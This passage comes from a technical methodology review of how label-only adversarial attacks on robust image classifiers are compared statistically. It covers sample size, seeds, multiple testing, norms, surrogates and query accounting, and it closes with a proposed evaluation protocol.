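If 6% of images are discordant, with only the better attack succeeding on 4% and only the other on 2%, about 1,200 images are enough to detect the two-point gap. If 10% are discordant, detecting the same gap takes about 2,000. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the obstacle is computing time. With a limit of 1,000 queries per image, each attack uses at most 1.2 million queries on 1,200 images.

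A sample of 200 images would probably miss the same lead. On average, 12 images would be discordant, and the better attack would have to win at least ten of them for its lead to be significant. If it wins each with a probability of two thirds, this happens only about 18% of the time. Even then, the result would overstate the lead, because winning ten of 12 means a lead of at least eight images, or 4 points, which is twice the true figure. Significant leads in small tests tend to be exaggerated in this way.

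The 5.5-point lead on ImageNet is easier to detect. If 20% of the images were discordant, meaning that only one of the two attacks succeeded, a test on about 520 images would have 80% power. That is still more than twice the number Liu and colleagues used.

### Random seeds

ADBA and RayS make no random choices. Wang and colleagues point out that ADBA produces the same adversarial example every time it attacks the same image. DPAttack starts from random patterns, and the variant that chooses its square size also picks at random among sizes it can't distinguish. DPAttack's results therefore depend on the seed (the number that fixes the sequence of random choices), as do those of HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT and ARS-OPT.

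Running an attack with several seeds reduces this variation, but it doesn't replace a larger sample of images. Let πᵢ be the share of repeated runs in which an attack breaks image i. With s runs on each of n images, the variance of the average success rate is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\pi_i)}{n}+\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_i(1-\pi_i)\big]}{n\,s}.$$

Running an attack with more seeds reduces only the error from the attack's own randomness. Suppose a hypothetical attack always breaks 15% of images, breaks another 10% in half of its runs, and never breaks the rest. Its true success rate is 20%. With 200 images, the standard error is 2.8 points after one run and stays at about 2.6 points or more however many runs are averaged, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of images.

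In the same example, the gap between two runs of the attack on the same 200 images would have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, or about three images. Two runs of the same attack could then easily differ by almost as much as DPAttack leads RayS on CIFAR-10. McNemar's test allows for this variation if the random choices are independent from image to image, because an image on which only one attack succeeds counts as discordant even if the success was luck. The test doesn't allow for someone running an attack several times and reporting the best run.

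An attack that makes no random choices still has sampling error. In the main comparison by Wang and colleagues, ADBA averages 693.7 queries on a standard vision transformer, but in a later table that breaks the counts down by iteration, it averages 768.4. The average also differs on EfficientNet-B0 (360.5 and 428.3), but is identical on VGG-19 and DenseNet-161. ADBA always gives the same result on the same image with the same settings, so either the images or the settings must have changed between the tables. A different draw of images could easily have this effect, because a few images that need many queries can raise the average far above the median, which was only 202 on the vision transformer.

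### Success rates that fall as the budget rises

If nothing else changes, a larger query budget should never reduce an attack's success rate on the same images, because an attack that succeeds within 100 queries also succeeds within 150. Yet the success rates that Liu and colleagues report for BounceAttack, HopSkipJump and TtBA sometimes fall as the budget grows. On a standard CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, BounceAttack with a targeted start succeeded on 27.5% of images (55 images) with 100 queries, 19.5% (39 images) with 150, and 26.0% with 200.

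If the two results came from separate samples, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Different seeds on the same images would normally produce a smaller difference. The query counts suggest that chance is not the main reason for the gap. With the budget of 100, the median was 41 queries, so about 28 images took no more than 41. If the settings were otherwise the same, those 28 would also succeed within 41 queries under the larger budget. They would make up most of its 39 successes, so its median could not be above 41, but the reported median is 80.

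The same thing happened on a second network, VGG-16, where BounceAttack's success rate fell from 22.5% to 16.0% and then rose to 27.0% at the same three budgets. Its median rose from 41 to 79 between 100 and 150 queries. Over the same interval, HopSkipJump's median rose from 49 to 89 on both networks.

A change of settings would explain these jumps. By default, HopSkipJump and BounceAttack use a batch of 100 queries for each slope estimate. This gives no successes when the budget is below 100, so Liu and colleagues chose other batch sizes by grid search. A larger batch would delay the first step and raise the median. But reusing the settings from the 100-query budget at 150 queries should have given a success rate of around 27.5% or more, so they evidently missed a better option or didn't run the search for every budget. They don't list the batch sizes they chose.

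RayS has no batch size, but one of its results is also odd. On a CLIP model, its success rate fell from 96.5% to 95.5% when the budget rose from 30,000 to 40,000 queries, and its average query count fell from 3,024 to 1,211. A longer run could only add successes that took more than 30,000 queries, which would raise the average. The results for 40,000 queries must therefore come from different images or a different version of the attack, or contain a misprint.

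DPAttack's figures for the CLIP model at different budgets don't come from one continuous run either, although its success rate doesn't fall. Between the same two budgets, the median for the variant with fixed squares fell from 171 to 141 queries, while its successes rose from 198 images to 199. One extra success after 30,000 queries can't lower the median, so Liu and colleagues probably ran the attack again with new random choices.

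The main comparison on the robust networks uses a single budget, so this check isn't possible there. On the standard networks, some of the paper's success rates moved by several points for reasons unrelated to how good the attacks are. BounceAttack's rate shifted by as much as 8 points, more than any of DPAttack's leads over RayS and ADBA on the robust networks. The shift affects the slope-based attacks most, but it is too small to explain their deficit on the robust ImageNet network.

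### Several attacks and several networks

The more comparisons a paper makes, the more likely one of them is to look significant by chance. Comparing the two DPAttack variants with RayS and ADBA on two robust networks gives eight tests. If all the attacks were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 34%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% level by the number of tests, which gives 0.00625 here. At that level, the 11-image lead over ADBA on ImageNet would be significant only if ADBA broke at most one image that the leading attack missed, and the 12-image lead over RayS only if RayS broke at most two such images. The correction is stricter than necessary because the tests share images and attacks, so their results tend to agree.

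Reporting the better of two variants also inflates a lead. Suppose the two DPAttack variants were equally good on CIFAR-10 but disagreed on 12 of the 200 images. The better result would then overstate their shared success rate by about 1.4 images out of 200 on average, which is about a third of the four-image lead over RayS. Choosing settings on the test images can inflate the lead further.

Xu and colleagues say that their methods surpass 13 earlier attacks. This claim requires all 13 comparisons to hold, so it needs no correction for the number of tests, and the comparison with the closest rival matters most. A win over some unspecified rival would mean little, because 13 independent tests against equally good rivals would have a 49% chance of producing at least one significant result at the 5% level.

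Repeating a comparison on more networks can strengthen the evidence even when no single gap is significant. Liu and colleagues compared DPAttack with ADBA at 500 queries on six more standard ImageNet networks, including EfficientNet-B0, ConvNeXt and Swin. The variant with fixed squares led on all six, by between one and 31 images. If a fair coin toss decided which attack led on each network, six wins out of six would give p = 0.031. The variant that chooses its squares led on four and trailed on two, a result that chance could easily produce (p = 0.69).

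There are only two robust networks, so a count of wins can't reach significance at the 5% level. Pooling the images from both networks helps a little. DPAttack with fixed squares breaks 146 of the 400 images, 16 more than either RayS or ADBA. That lead is significant if at most 58 of the 400 images (14.5%) were broken by one attack but not the other. The limit for DPAttack's lead over ADBA on ImageNet alone is 12.5%. The pooled result would show only that DPAttack was better across this mixture of images, and most of the 16 come from ImageNet.

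The results at the other radii are weaker evidence than they seem. On the robust ImageNet network, DPAttack with fixed squares leads ADBA by four images at a radius of 0.03, one at 0.08 and three at 0.10. None of these gaps could be significant alone, and they may not be independent, because the same attack may do better at several radii on an image near the decision boundary.

### What recent papers report

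Liu and colleagues took their sample size of 200 from the BounceAttack paper. Most other work on label-only attacks against robust models uses more images. The table gives the approximate 95% margin of error for a success rate near 20%. It also gives the size of a six-image gap, which is the smallest gap that can be significant, whatever the sample size.

| Comparison | Images | Margin of error | Six images |
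|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, DPAttack | 200 | ±5.5 points | 3 points |
| Wang and colleagues, ADBA on standard models | 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 0.6 points |
| Xu and colleagues, l2 attacks on robust models | 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 0.6 points |
| Yuan and colleagues, GuidedRay on robust models | 1,000 | ±2.5 points | 0.6 points |
| Djilani and colleagues, RobustBlack | 5,000 | ±1.1 points | 0.12 points |
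| Chen and Gu, ranking of defended models | 10,000 | ±0.8 points | 0.06 points |

Liu and colleagues report single success rates without intervals, as do Wang and colleagues, who drew 1,000 correctly classified images for each model. Liu and colleagues do give p-values for the correlations between a model's sensitivity to each frequency and the image statistics, but they cite no test when they call the gains on robust models "significant". Wang and colleagues' point about repeated runs applies to ADBA, but three of the four attacks they compare it with (OPT, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump) do make random choices.

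Using 1,000 images instead of 200 can make a two-point lead statistically significant. If 6% of images are discordant, a 200-image test would have 12 discordant images, split eight to four in favour of the newer attack, giving p = 0.39. With 1,000 images, there would be 60, split 40 to 20, and p would be about 0.01.

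## Whether the attacks were compared on equal terms

A larger sample makes a comparison more precise, but it can't correct a biased setup. The experimenters' choices of images, radius, norm, query budget and settings can create a lead or hide one.

### Which images count

Some test images have the wrong label before any attack begins, and robust models get more of these wrong than standard models do. Let a be the model's clean accuracy and s the share of correctly labelled images that an attack breaks. An experimenter who counts every wrong final label as a success reports

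$$(1-a)+a\,s$$

instead of s. On the robust ImageNet WideResNet-50-2 from 2020, with a clean accuracy of 68.46%, an attack that did nothing would score 31.5%. On the standard ResNet-50 it would score 23.5%, so it would seem to work better on the robust model. This way of counting also shrinks leads. Two attacks that break 20% and 25% of the correctly labelled images would score 45.2% and 48.7% on the robust model, a lead of 3.4 points instead of 5.

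The success formula of Liu and colleagues would count these initial mistakes as successes, but their results show that they didn't count them that way. On the standard ResNet-50, HopSkipJump and ADBA both score 0.0% with a budget of five queries, although such networks mislabel about a quarter of ImageNet. On the robust ImageNet network, TtBA scores only 3.5% after 1,000 queries. Few of the initial mistakes can have stayed in the sample as failures either, because DPAttack breaks 87% of the images at a radius of 0.10. Liu and colleagues most likely removed the mislabelled images before running the attacks.

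Success rates from different papers are still hard to compare when their denominators differ. Chen and Gu report that RayS reduced an adversarially trained model's accuracy from 87.4% to 54.0%. Subtracting 54.0% from 100% gives a success rate of 46%, but RayS fooled the model on only 38% of the images it had labelled correctly. Djilani and colleagues count an attack as successful if the final label differs from the model's original one. Under this rule, if images that the model initially mislabelled stay in the sample, an attack can succeed on one of them by changing its label to the correct one.

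Excluding misclassified images from the test set can also favour one kind of attack. For their tests on CLIP, Ma and colleagues selected 1,000 images that CLIP and all five surrogate models classified correctly. A surrogate that mislabels an image is a poor guide to the boundary of the correct class, so this filter probably helps the attacks that use surrogates. It may also leave images that are unusually easy to classify and therefore harder to attack.

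### Attack radius and training radius

Liu and colleagues don't give a radius with their main results on robust networks. For ImageNet it was 0.05, or 1.6 times the network's training radius, because the success rates, means and medians at 0.05 in their separate comparison at four radii all match the main results. For the CIFAR-10 network the radius remains uncertain. RayS's success rate of about 20% after 1,000 queries could come from a moderately robust model at 0.031 or a stronger one at 0.05.

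Testing beyond the training radius is legitimate, but it measures how an attack performs on perturbations larger than those the classifier was trained to withstand.

The radius also affects the size of a lead, because when many images have boundary distances close to the radius, slightly shorter distances produce a large lead. On the robust ImageNet network, ADBA's success rate rises by nearly one point for every 0.001 added to the radius around 0.05. ADBA would need a radius of about 0.056 to match DPAttack's 50.5% at 0.05, so DPAttack's 5.5-point lead corresponds to distances about 11% shorter.

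If DPAttack shortened every distance by 11%, it would lead by about 3 points at a radius of 0.03 and 6 points at 0.08. It actually leads by 2 points at 0.03 and half a point at 0.08, though with 200 images, chance could account for much of the unevenness.

The excess is even larger in the l2 tests. Xu and colleagues accept changes with an l2 length of up to about 12.3 on a 224-by-224 image. Ma and colleagues used a robust surrogate with an l2 training radius of only 3, and DeepFool needed an average change of only 3.6 on the robust ResNet-50 that Rahmati and colleagues tested. If the models that Xu and colleagues attacked are similar to these, nearly every image has an adversarial example well inside the limit, and the success rate mainly measures how quickly an attack approaches the boundary.

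### Success as a share of the white-box ceiling

A lead of two points means more on a model where no attack can break more than 25% of the images than on one where an attack can break them all. To allow for this, an experimenter can run AutoAttack on the same correctly labelled images at the same radius, and divide each attack's successes by the number of images that are known to be breakable:

$$\text{share of ceiling}=\frac{\text{images the attack breaks}}{\text{images that AutoAttack or any tested attack breaks}}.$$

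Suppose AutoAttack breaks 88 of 200 images on a robust model, an older decision-based attack breaks 40 of those 88, and a newer one breaks 44. The newer attack leads by 2 points in success rate, 22% to 20%. As a share of the images AutoAttack breaks, it leads by 4.5 points, 50% to 45.5%. On a standard model where AutoAttack breaks all 200 images, the newer attack would need to break nine more images than the older one to have the same 4.5-point lead. Dividing by the number of images AutoAttack breaks puts leads on different models on a common scale. It doesn't change which attack is ahead on a given model or whether the gap exceeds chance, since the images are the same.

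RobustBench's ImageNet figures are for a radius of 4/255, so they can't provide the ceiling for DPAttack's test at 0.05. But DPAttack's own success rate was 50.5%, so the ceiling must be between 50.5% and 100%. If we rescale the results to a ceiling of 100%, DPAttack's 5.5-point lead over ADBA becomes a lead of between 5.5 and 10.9 points. Its two variants had larger leads, of 12.5 and 16.5 points, on the standard ResNet-50 at 100 queries, the budget at which ADBA's success rate was similar to its rate on the robust network. The lower ceiling therefore can't fully explain why the lead is smaller on the robust network.

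The same calculation with Djilani and colleagues' results gives a similar answer for SignFlip.

| Robust model | SignFlip's success rate | SignFlip's success divided by AutoAttack's |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.60% | 9.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.29% | 9.8% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 3.79% | 8.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 1.42% | 5.5% |
| Swin-L | 1.65% | 6.4% |

AutoAttack also succeeds less often on the stronger models, which explains some of SignFlip's decline. But even relative to AutoAttack's, SignFlip's success rate fell by about 40% between ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-L.

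The ceiling must come from a strong attack. On Adversarial Interpolation Training, RayS succeeded on twice as many images as Chen and Gu's CW attack, so it would reach 200% of a ceiling set by CW. A result above 100% is a warning that the white-box attack has failed, which is why the denominator should include every tested attack's successes.

### Attacks scored in another norm

HopSkipJump, BounceAttack and TtBA estimate Euclidean normals, but Liu and colleagues measure their success on robust networks under an l-infinity limit. Their tests on a standard vision transformer, ViT-B-32, show how much the choice of norm can matter. The table gives success rates after 5,000 queries.

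| Attack | l-infinity limit of 0.05 | l2 limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 16.0% | 29.5% |
| BounceAttack, random start | 12.0% | 54.0% |
| BounceAttack, targeted start | 17.0% | 57.5% |
| DPAttack, fixed squares | 99.5% | 59.5% |
| DPAttack, squares chosen per image | 99.5% | 62.0% |

DPAttack's best variant leads BounceAttack by 82.5 points under l-infinity and by 4.5 points under l2. The two limits aren't equally strict. A pattern that changes every value by 0.05 has an l2 length of 19.4 on an ImageNet image, so the l2 limit of 5 lets DPAttack change each value by only about 0.013. BounceAttack can concentrate its change on fewer values, so it may stay within the l2 limit but exceed the l-infinity limit.

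The norm explains less on a standard ResNet-50, where BounceAttack reached only 9% under l2 after 5,000 queries. Tangent Attack, which was built for l2, reached 61.5% there, compared with 67.5% and 63.5% for the two DPAttack variants.

The low success rates of the slope-based attacks on robust networks, between 1.5% and 11%, are therefore good evidence that these attacks perform poorly under l-infinity, but little evidence of how they would rank under l2. The comparisons by Ma and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues have the opposite gap, because they leave out RayS, which supports only l-infinity. None of the three papers compares DPAttack with PARS-OPT, the leading methods for the two norms.

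Even within one norm, the choice of score can change which attack ranks higher. In targeted attacks on GC ViT, a standard transformer, Ma and colleagues gave each attack 20,000 queries. Prior-OPT with one surrogate had a smaller mean l2 change than Sign-OPT, 12.9 against 13.2, but a slightly lower success rate, 60.5% against 61.2%. The two scores can disagree because reducing a change from 40 to 30 improves the mean but still leaves the image above the 12.3 limit for success.

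### One budget or a whole curve

An attack that leads after a few queries doesn't always keep its lead as the number of queries grows. The examples below all come from standard models, with success rates from Liu and colleagues and mean l2 changes from Xu and colleagues.

| Attacks and target | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump and ADBA, CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, success rate | 27.0% and 10.0% at 50 queries | 43.5% and 56.0% at 150 |
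| GeoDA and Sign-OPT, Inception-v4, mean l2 change | 20.1 and 48.2 at 2,000 queries | 9.7 and 8.8 at 10,000 |
| GeoDA and Sign-OPT, Swin Transformer, mean l2 change | 36.9 and 53.4 at 2,000 queries | 19.1 and 9.9 at 10,000 |
| Prior-OPT and Prior-Sign-OPT, targeted attacks on Inception-v4, mean l2 change | 49.8 and 55.4 at 2,000 queries | 19.8 and 11.7 at 20,000 |

In each row, the attack that leads at the smaller query budget trails at the larger one. The number of queries at which the lead changes also depends on the target model. Sign-OPT overtakes GeoDA within 4,000 queries on the Swin Transformer, but only after 8,000 on Inception-v4.

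The main tests on robust models use very different query budgets. Liu and colleagues stop at 1,000 queries, Xu and colleagues consider budgets of up to 10,000, and Chen and Gu allow up to 40,000. A ranking at 1,000 queries favours attacks that start in a good direction and use few queries for their early comparisons. By 40,000 queries an attack can recover from a bad start, so its ranking depends on whether its search gets stuck.

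Plotting success against queries takes no additional runs if the settings stay fixed. The experimenter runs each attack up to the largest budget and records, for each image, the query at which it first comes within the radius. The success rate at any smaller budget is the share of images on which the attack came within the radius by that query.

A single curve may still understate what an attacker could achieve by knowing the query budget in advance. Ma and colleagues found that when Prior-OPT used fewer vectors for each gradient estimate against a Swin Transformer, it did better early in the attack but worse later. An attack tuned for 10,000 queries may therefore do worse at 1,000 than it would if tuned for that budget.

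### Who received the tuning

For DPAttack's fixed variant, Liu and colleagues use the square size with the highest average success across query budgets. The best size was 16 pixels on the robust ImageNet network, 4 on ViT-B-32 and 2 on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. An attacker who sees only labels would have to use queries to find the best size. Liu and colleagues suggest tuning the size on a few images first, which would be fair if those images were excluded from the test and the queries used for tuning were counted.

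The dynamic variant chooses a size for each image and counts the queries this takes toward its budget, so its results are closer to what an attacker could achieve against an unfamiliar model. Its leads are smaller, at 3.5 points over ADBA on the robust ImageNet network and half a point (one image) over RayS on the robust CIFAR-10 network.

Part of the difference between the variants could come from selection. Suppose four block sizes were equally good, and two runs on the same 200 images typically differed by 1.6 points, as in the earlier example of a randomised attack. The best of the four would beat their average by about 1.2 points through luck alone. Averaging over several budgets would reduce this effect.

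Liu and colleagues also treated the baselines unevenly. They searched for good batch sizes for HopSkipJump, BounceAttack and Tangent Attack, whereas RayS has almost nothing to tune. Their description of ADBA seems to match the plain version, not ADBA-md, which Wang and colleagues found to need about 20% fewer queries per comparison. On the standard ResNet-50, ADBA's success rate rises from 49.5% at 100 queries to 71.0% at 200, so using 20% fewer queries would add about 5 points at the lower budget, a substantial part of DPAttack's 12.5-to-16.5-point lead there. On the robust network, ADBA seems to gain nothing between 500 and 1,000 queries, so ADBA-md would probably make little difference.

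A comparison across papers raises a more serious doubt about HopSkipJump. Tangent Attack is a close relative that changes how HopSkipJump moves after estimating the boundary's normal. In the untargeted tests of Ma and colleagues on a vision transformer, the two attacks were almost level at every budget, with mean l2 changes of 9.0 and 9.1 after 5,000 queries. Xu and colleagues found the same on a Swin Transformer, where the figures after 10,000 queries were 10.6 and 10.5. Yet under the l2 limit of 5, Liu and colleagues report these success rates after 5,000 queries:

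| Standard ImageNet model | HopSkipJump | Tangent Attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 10.0% | 61.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 9.5% | 66.0% |
| ViT-B-32 | 29.5% | 55.5% |

The targets and scores differ between the papers, but a 50-point gap between two attacks that usually perform about equally well suggests a problem with the settings or the implementation. HopSkipJump's success rate on the ResNet-50 also rose only from 8.0% to 10.0% after 500 queries, as if the search had stalled.

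This matters for the robust networks, where HopSkipJump trails the sign-pattern attacks by 34 points or more on ImageNet. HopSkipJump was also far behind RayS in Chen and Gu's separate tests on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. It therefore seems to be weaker than the sign-pattern attacks under l-infinity, but Liu and colleagues may overstate the gap.

A baseline's name doesn't always identify the algorithm. The "Sign-OPT" that Ma and colleagues analyse is their own extension of the original, which makes the random vectors mutually perpendicular. They also translated the official SurFree code into another programming framework. In their experiments, Prior-OPT uses the same settings as Sign-OPT, including the number of vectors per gradient estimate. This is a good way to isolate the benefit of a surrogate, but it doesn't show how the two attacks would compare with each at its best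 settings.

### Surrogates and other help

When attacking robust models, PARS-OPT and Prior-OPT use information from surrogate models that Sign-OPT, HopSkipJump and DPAttack don't have. In Ma and colleagues' tests on defended ImageNet networks, both the targets and the surrogates were ResNet-50s. Some of the surrogates were adversarially trained with an l-infinity radius of 4/255 or 8/255, and another with an l2 radius of 3. The strongest version of Prior-OPT used two surrogates. An attacker with these surrogates has correctly guessed both the type of network and the type of defence.

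Results on standard models suggest how much the first guess helps. The table gives the mean l2 change with a ResNet-50 as the only surrogate.

| Target and budget | Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, 2,000 queries | 21.2 | 7.1 |
| ResNet-101, 10,000 queries | 4.8 | 2.2 |
| Swin Transformer, 2,000 queries | 53.4 | 39.4 |
| Swin Transformer, 10,000 queries | 9.9 | 9.6 |

When the target is closely related to the surrogate, using the surrogate cuts the mean change to the image by two thirds at 2,000 queries and by more than half at 10,000. When the target is a transformer, most of the benefit is gone by 10,000 queries. So tests that use a robust ResNet-50 to guide attacks on other robust ResNet-50s probably show surrogates near their best.

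Any lead PARS-OPT has over HopSkipJump therefore reflects both its algorithm and its access to a similar robust model. Comparing PARS-OPT with Prior-OPT isolates the effect of the algorithm better, because Xu and colleagues gave both the same surrogate. So does comparing ARS-OPT with Sign-OPT, since neither uses a surrogate.

Attacks that use the same surrogate can still start from different directions. Ma and colleagues tested this by running PGD on the surrogate to find a starting direction for Prior-OPT, then giving the same kind of start to SQBA, an attack that combines surrogate gradients with HopSkipJump's estimates. On Inception-v4 at 1,000 queries, Prior-OPT with the PGD start had a mean change of 22.9, ahead of ordinary SQBA at 26.1. With its own PGD start, SQBA reached 22.7, so Prior-OPT no longer had an early lead. By 10,000 queries Prior-OPT was clearly ahead, at 4.5 against 7.0,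 and that later lead must come from the search.

Searching a smaller space helps some attacks in a similar way. QEBA, a modification of HopSkipJump, samples its random vectors from a reduced space, and Xu and colleagues tested a version of ARS-OPT that does the same. After 10,000 untargeted queries, QEBA's mean change to the image was slightly smaller on Inception-v4 (3.7 against 3.9), but ARS-OPT's was much smaller on the Swin Transformer (4.0 against 7.0). Neither attack used a surrogate here, so with a reduced space alone, momentum gave ARS-OPT a lead on only one of these two standard models.

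Query counts also leave out computing time on the surrogate model. Ma and colleagues measured 112 seconds for Sign-OPT to make 10,000 queries against a ResNet-101, and 342 seconds for Prior-OPT, which uses a surrogate. The extra time hardly matters to an attacker whose queries are expensive or closely watched, but it matters to a researcher testing thousands of images.

### Average queries when some attacks fail

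Suppose that attack A breaks 40 images, using 100 queries on each. Attack B breaks the same 40 at the same cost, and then breaks ten more that take 600 queries each. A's average is 100 queries and B's is

$$\frac{40\times100+10\times600}{50}=200,$$

although B is never slower on any image. Averaging over successes alone penalises an attack for solving hard images.

The simplest remedy is to charge every failure the full budget. If the test has 100 images and a budget of 1,000 queries, A fails on 60 and B on 50. Their averages become 640 and 600, which puts B ahead. In general, with success rate S, mean m over successes and budget Q, the corrected average is

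$$Sm+(1-S)Q .$$

It is also the area above the success curve from zero queries up to the budget, so an attack scores better if it solves more images or solves them sooner.

A reader can calculate the following results from published tables. They are for the robust networks of Liu and colleagues, with a budget of 1,000 queries.

| Attack | ImageNet, successes only | ImageNet, failures at 1,000 | CIFAR-10, successes only | CIFAR-10, failures at 1,000 |
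|---|---|---|---|---|
| BounceAttack, targeted start | 84 | 899 | 58 | 967 |
| RayS | 189 | 639 | 290 | 854 |
| ADBA | 143 | 614 | 211 | 842 |
| DPAttack, fixed squares | 143 | 567 | 234 | 828 |
| DPAttack, squares chosen per image | 191 | 608 | 205 | 833 |

BounceAttack has the lowest average query count in the table when only successes are counted, but the highest when failures are included. On ImageNet, the dynamic variant of DPAttack seems to need a third more queries than ADBA when only successes are counted, but it needs slightly fewer when failures are included. With failures included, DPAttack's fixed variant has the lowest average on both networks, about 8% below ADBA's on ImageNet and 2% below it on CIFAR-10. These figures are subject to the same uncertainty about sampling and block size as the success rates.

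The corrected average depends on the budget, because each failure counts as more queries when the budget is higher. If raising the budget from 1,000 to 10,000 queries let neither ADBA nor the fixed variant solve another ImageNet image, the gap between their averages would still grow from 47 queries to more than 500. Comparing two attacks only on images that both solve avoids this dependence. In the example above, this comparison gives A and B the same average of 100, but it ignores the ten images that only B can solve.

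## What a fair comparison requires

Several published guidelines and benchmarks address these problems. Most concern defences or white-box attacks, so their advice needs some adapting for label-only attacks on robust models.

### What the guidelines cover

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the most detailed checklist, written for researchers testing a defence they propose. It recommends trying at least one label-only attack, mainly to detect gradient masking. A white-box attack should do better on almost every image, so it is a warning sign of masking if the label-only attack succeeds on images where the white-box attack fails.

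Much of Carlini and colleagues' checklist also applies to comparing attacks. They want researchers to confirm that success rises with the radius, check whether doubling the number of iterations still raises it, and publish every setting along with how they chose it. They warn against following the list mechanically. A useless defence could pass every item, and Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the strongest defences at the time, didn't pass them all.

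RobustBench also tests defences. Croce and colleagues restrict which models can enter, run AutoAttack on them, and invite other researchers to submit attacks adapted to a particular model. AutoAttack contains no label-only attack, so the RobustBench ranking can't show which label-only attack is better. RobustBench is still useful for comparing these attacks because it gives access to more than 80 robust models and a white-box result for each.

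*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) is the closest thing to a benchmark for decision-based attacks on robust models. It puts 13 attacks into one codebase and tests them on five adversarially trained networks, two WideResNet-28-10s for CIFAR-10 and three ResNet-50s for ImageNet. The attacks date from 2017 to 2023, so ADBA, DPAttack and PARS-OPT are missing.

Shared code doesn't guarantee reliable results. In targeted tests on ImageNet at a radius of 0.03, with up to 100,000 queries, Zheng and colleagues report that RayS and SignFlip succeeded on more than 70% of images against every defence. Three relatives of HopSkipJump reached about 40%, and OPT and Sign-OPT often failed on every image. RayS also beats slope-based attacks in other tests, but 70% is surprisingly high. In Djilani and colleagues' untargeted tests, which are easier for an attacker, AutoAttack broke only 44% of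 images on a robust ResNet-50, at about half the radius. One of Zheng and colleagues' two robust networks was trained at a radius of only 1/255, which might explain the high success rate against that network but not against the other.

Zheng and colleagues also list a clean accuracy of 60.75% for a robust CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28-10 trained with synthetic images. RobustBench gives 60.73% as the *robust* accuracy of a model that fits this description, so they may have copied the wrong figure. A published list of the images each model labelled correctly would show whether they did.

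Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 attacks that work without the model's parameters. They mainly advise comparing attacks that have the same information about the target. They also recommend testing on robust targets, because nearly every attack succeeds on easy ones. On one adversarially trained network, the best and worst transfer attacks differed by about 30 points. However, their own comparison of two label-only attacks used a standard Inception-v3.

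Two later benchmarks don't focus on decision-based attacks. *AttackBench* (2024) ranks gradient-based attacks. *PRBench* (2025) covers probabilistic robustness, which concerns how likely a random change to an image is to alter the classifier's label, rather than whether an attacker can find a change that does.

| Guideline or benchmark | Main purpose | Label-only attacks on robust models |
|---|---|---|
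| Carlini and colleagues | Testing a defence | Recommends at least one, to detect gradient masking |
| Croce and colleagues | Ranking defences | None in the standard test |
| Zheng and colleagues | Ranking attacks without parameter access | 13 attacks, five robust networks |
| Suya and colleagues | Advice on comparing such attacks | Recommends robust targets, but tests only transfer attacks on them |
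| *AttackBench* | Ranking gradient-based attacks | None |

### Where the advice conflicts

Studies differ on what counts as a query. *AttackBench* limits the total number of forward and backward calls to the model, where a backward call computes a gradient. Label-only attacks make no backward calls to the target, but some make them to a surrogate. Zheng and colleagues count only queries to the target, so their count leaves out the surrogate calls made by CISA, the attack they rank first.

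Suya and colleagues recommend reporting running time as well as queries. In their test on Inception-v3, an attack that chooses each query by Bayesian optimisation beat RayS when both were limited to the same small number of queries, but RayS succeeded far more often when both ran for the same time.

Access to surrogate models can greatly distort a comparison. ODS-RGF, a score-based attack, needed 1,242 queries on average, against 2,317 for the older Square Attack, but only ODS-RGF had access to four surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four models. They first tried adversarial examples made on the surrogates, then ran Square Attack on the images where these failed. This reduced Square Attack's average to 117 queries, far fewer than ODS-RGF needed.

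Carlini and colleagues are sceptical of small budgets, since few realistic attackers could manage 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. That is reasonable for a white-box attacker, who runs the model on their own computer, but a label-only attacker may pay for each query or risk being detected. Success after 1,000 queries therefore matters even if the attack would improve with 100,000.

The sources also differ on whether to fix a radius. RobustBench fixes one for each ranking. Carlini and colleagues prefer a curve of success against radius, and they recommend reporting the mean or median distance for attacks that don't limit it. Zheng and colleagues fix a radius for their success rates, but they leave out decision-based attacks when they vary the radius, arguing that a limit doesn't suit attacks that start with a large change and reduce it.

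A single run of an attack that keeps reducing the change to each image gives both the median distance and the curve of success rate against radius. The run ends with a final distance for each image, and the success rate at any radius is the share of images whose distance is no larger than that radius.

The comparison still needs a main radius. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that 8/255, RobustBench's default, permits changes so large that simple detectors catch almost all of AutoAttack's images. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the limits the defence is claimed to withstand. For an adversarially trained network, this is a reason to use the training radius for the main results and report larger radii as secondary results.

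Zheng and colleagues use the settings from each attack's original paper where they can. This treats the attacks consistently, but many of those settings come from tests on standard networks. Carlini and colleagues warn that default settings may work badly against an unfamiliar defence, which is a good reason to retune every attack on robust models.

On sample size, Zheng and colleagues drew five sets of 1,000 ImageNet images and found that success rates barely changed between them. They conclude that one set is enough. By their own formula, the standard deviation of a success rate from 1,000 images is at most

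$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{1000}}\approx 1.6\text{ points}.$$

That is small enough to distinguish attacks that differ by 20 points, but determining whether a two-point lead is real requires comparing the attacks image by image.

### A worked protocol

The design below tests whether DPAttack outperforms ADBA on robust ImageNet models under an l-infinity limit. It compares six attacks, none of which uses a surrogate model.

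| Part of the test | Choice |
|---|---|
| Robust models | A WideResNet-50-2 with ordinary adversarial training and a Swin-B transformer with a stronger training method, both trained at 4/255 |
| Test images | 1,000 random validation images that both models label correctly |
| Attacks | DPAttack with squares chosen per image, ADBA, RayS, SignFlip, HopSkipJump and BounceAttack |
| Tuning | 100 other images, with up to eight settings per attack |
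| Radius | 4/255 for the main result, 8/255 as a secondary result |
| Query budget | 1,000 for the main result, 100 and 10,000 as secondary results |
| Random seeds | Three per attack |
| Main comparison | DPAttack against ADBA on the WideResNet |
| White-box ceiling | AutoAttack on the same images at both radii |

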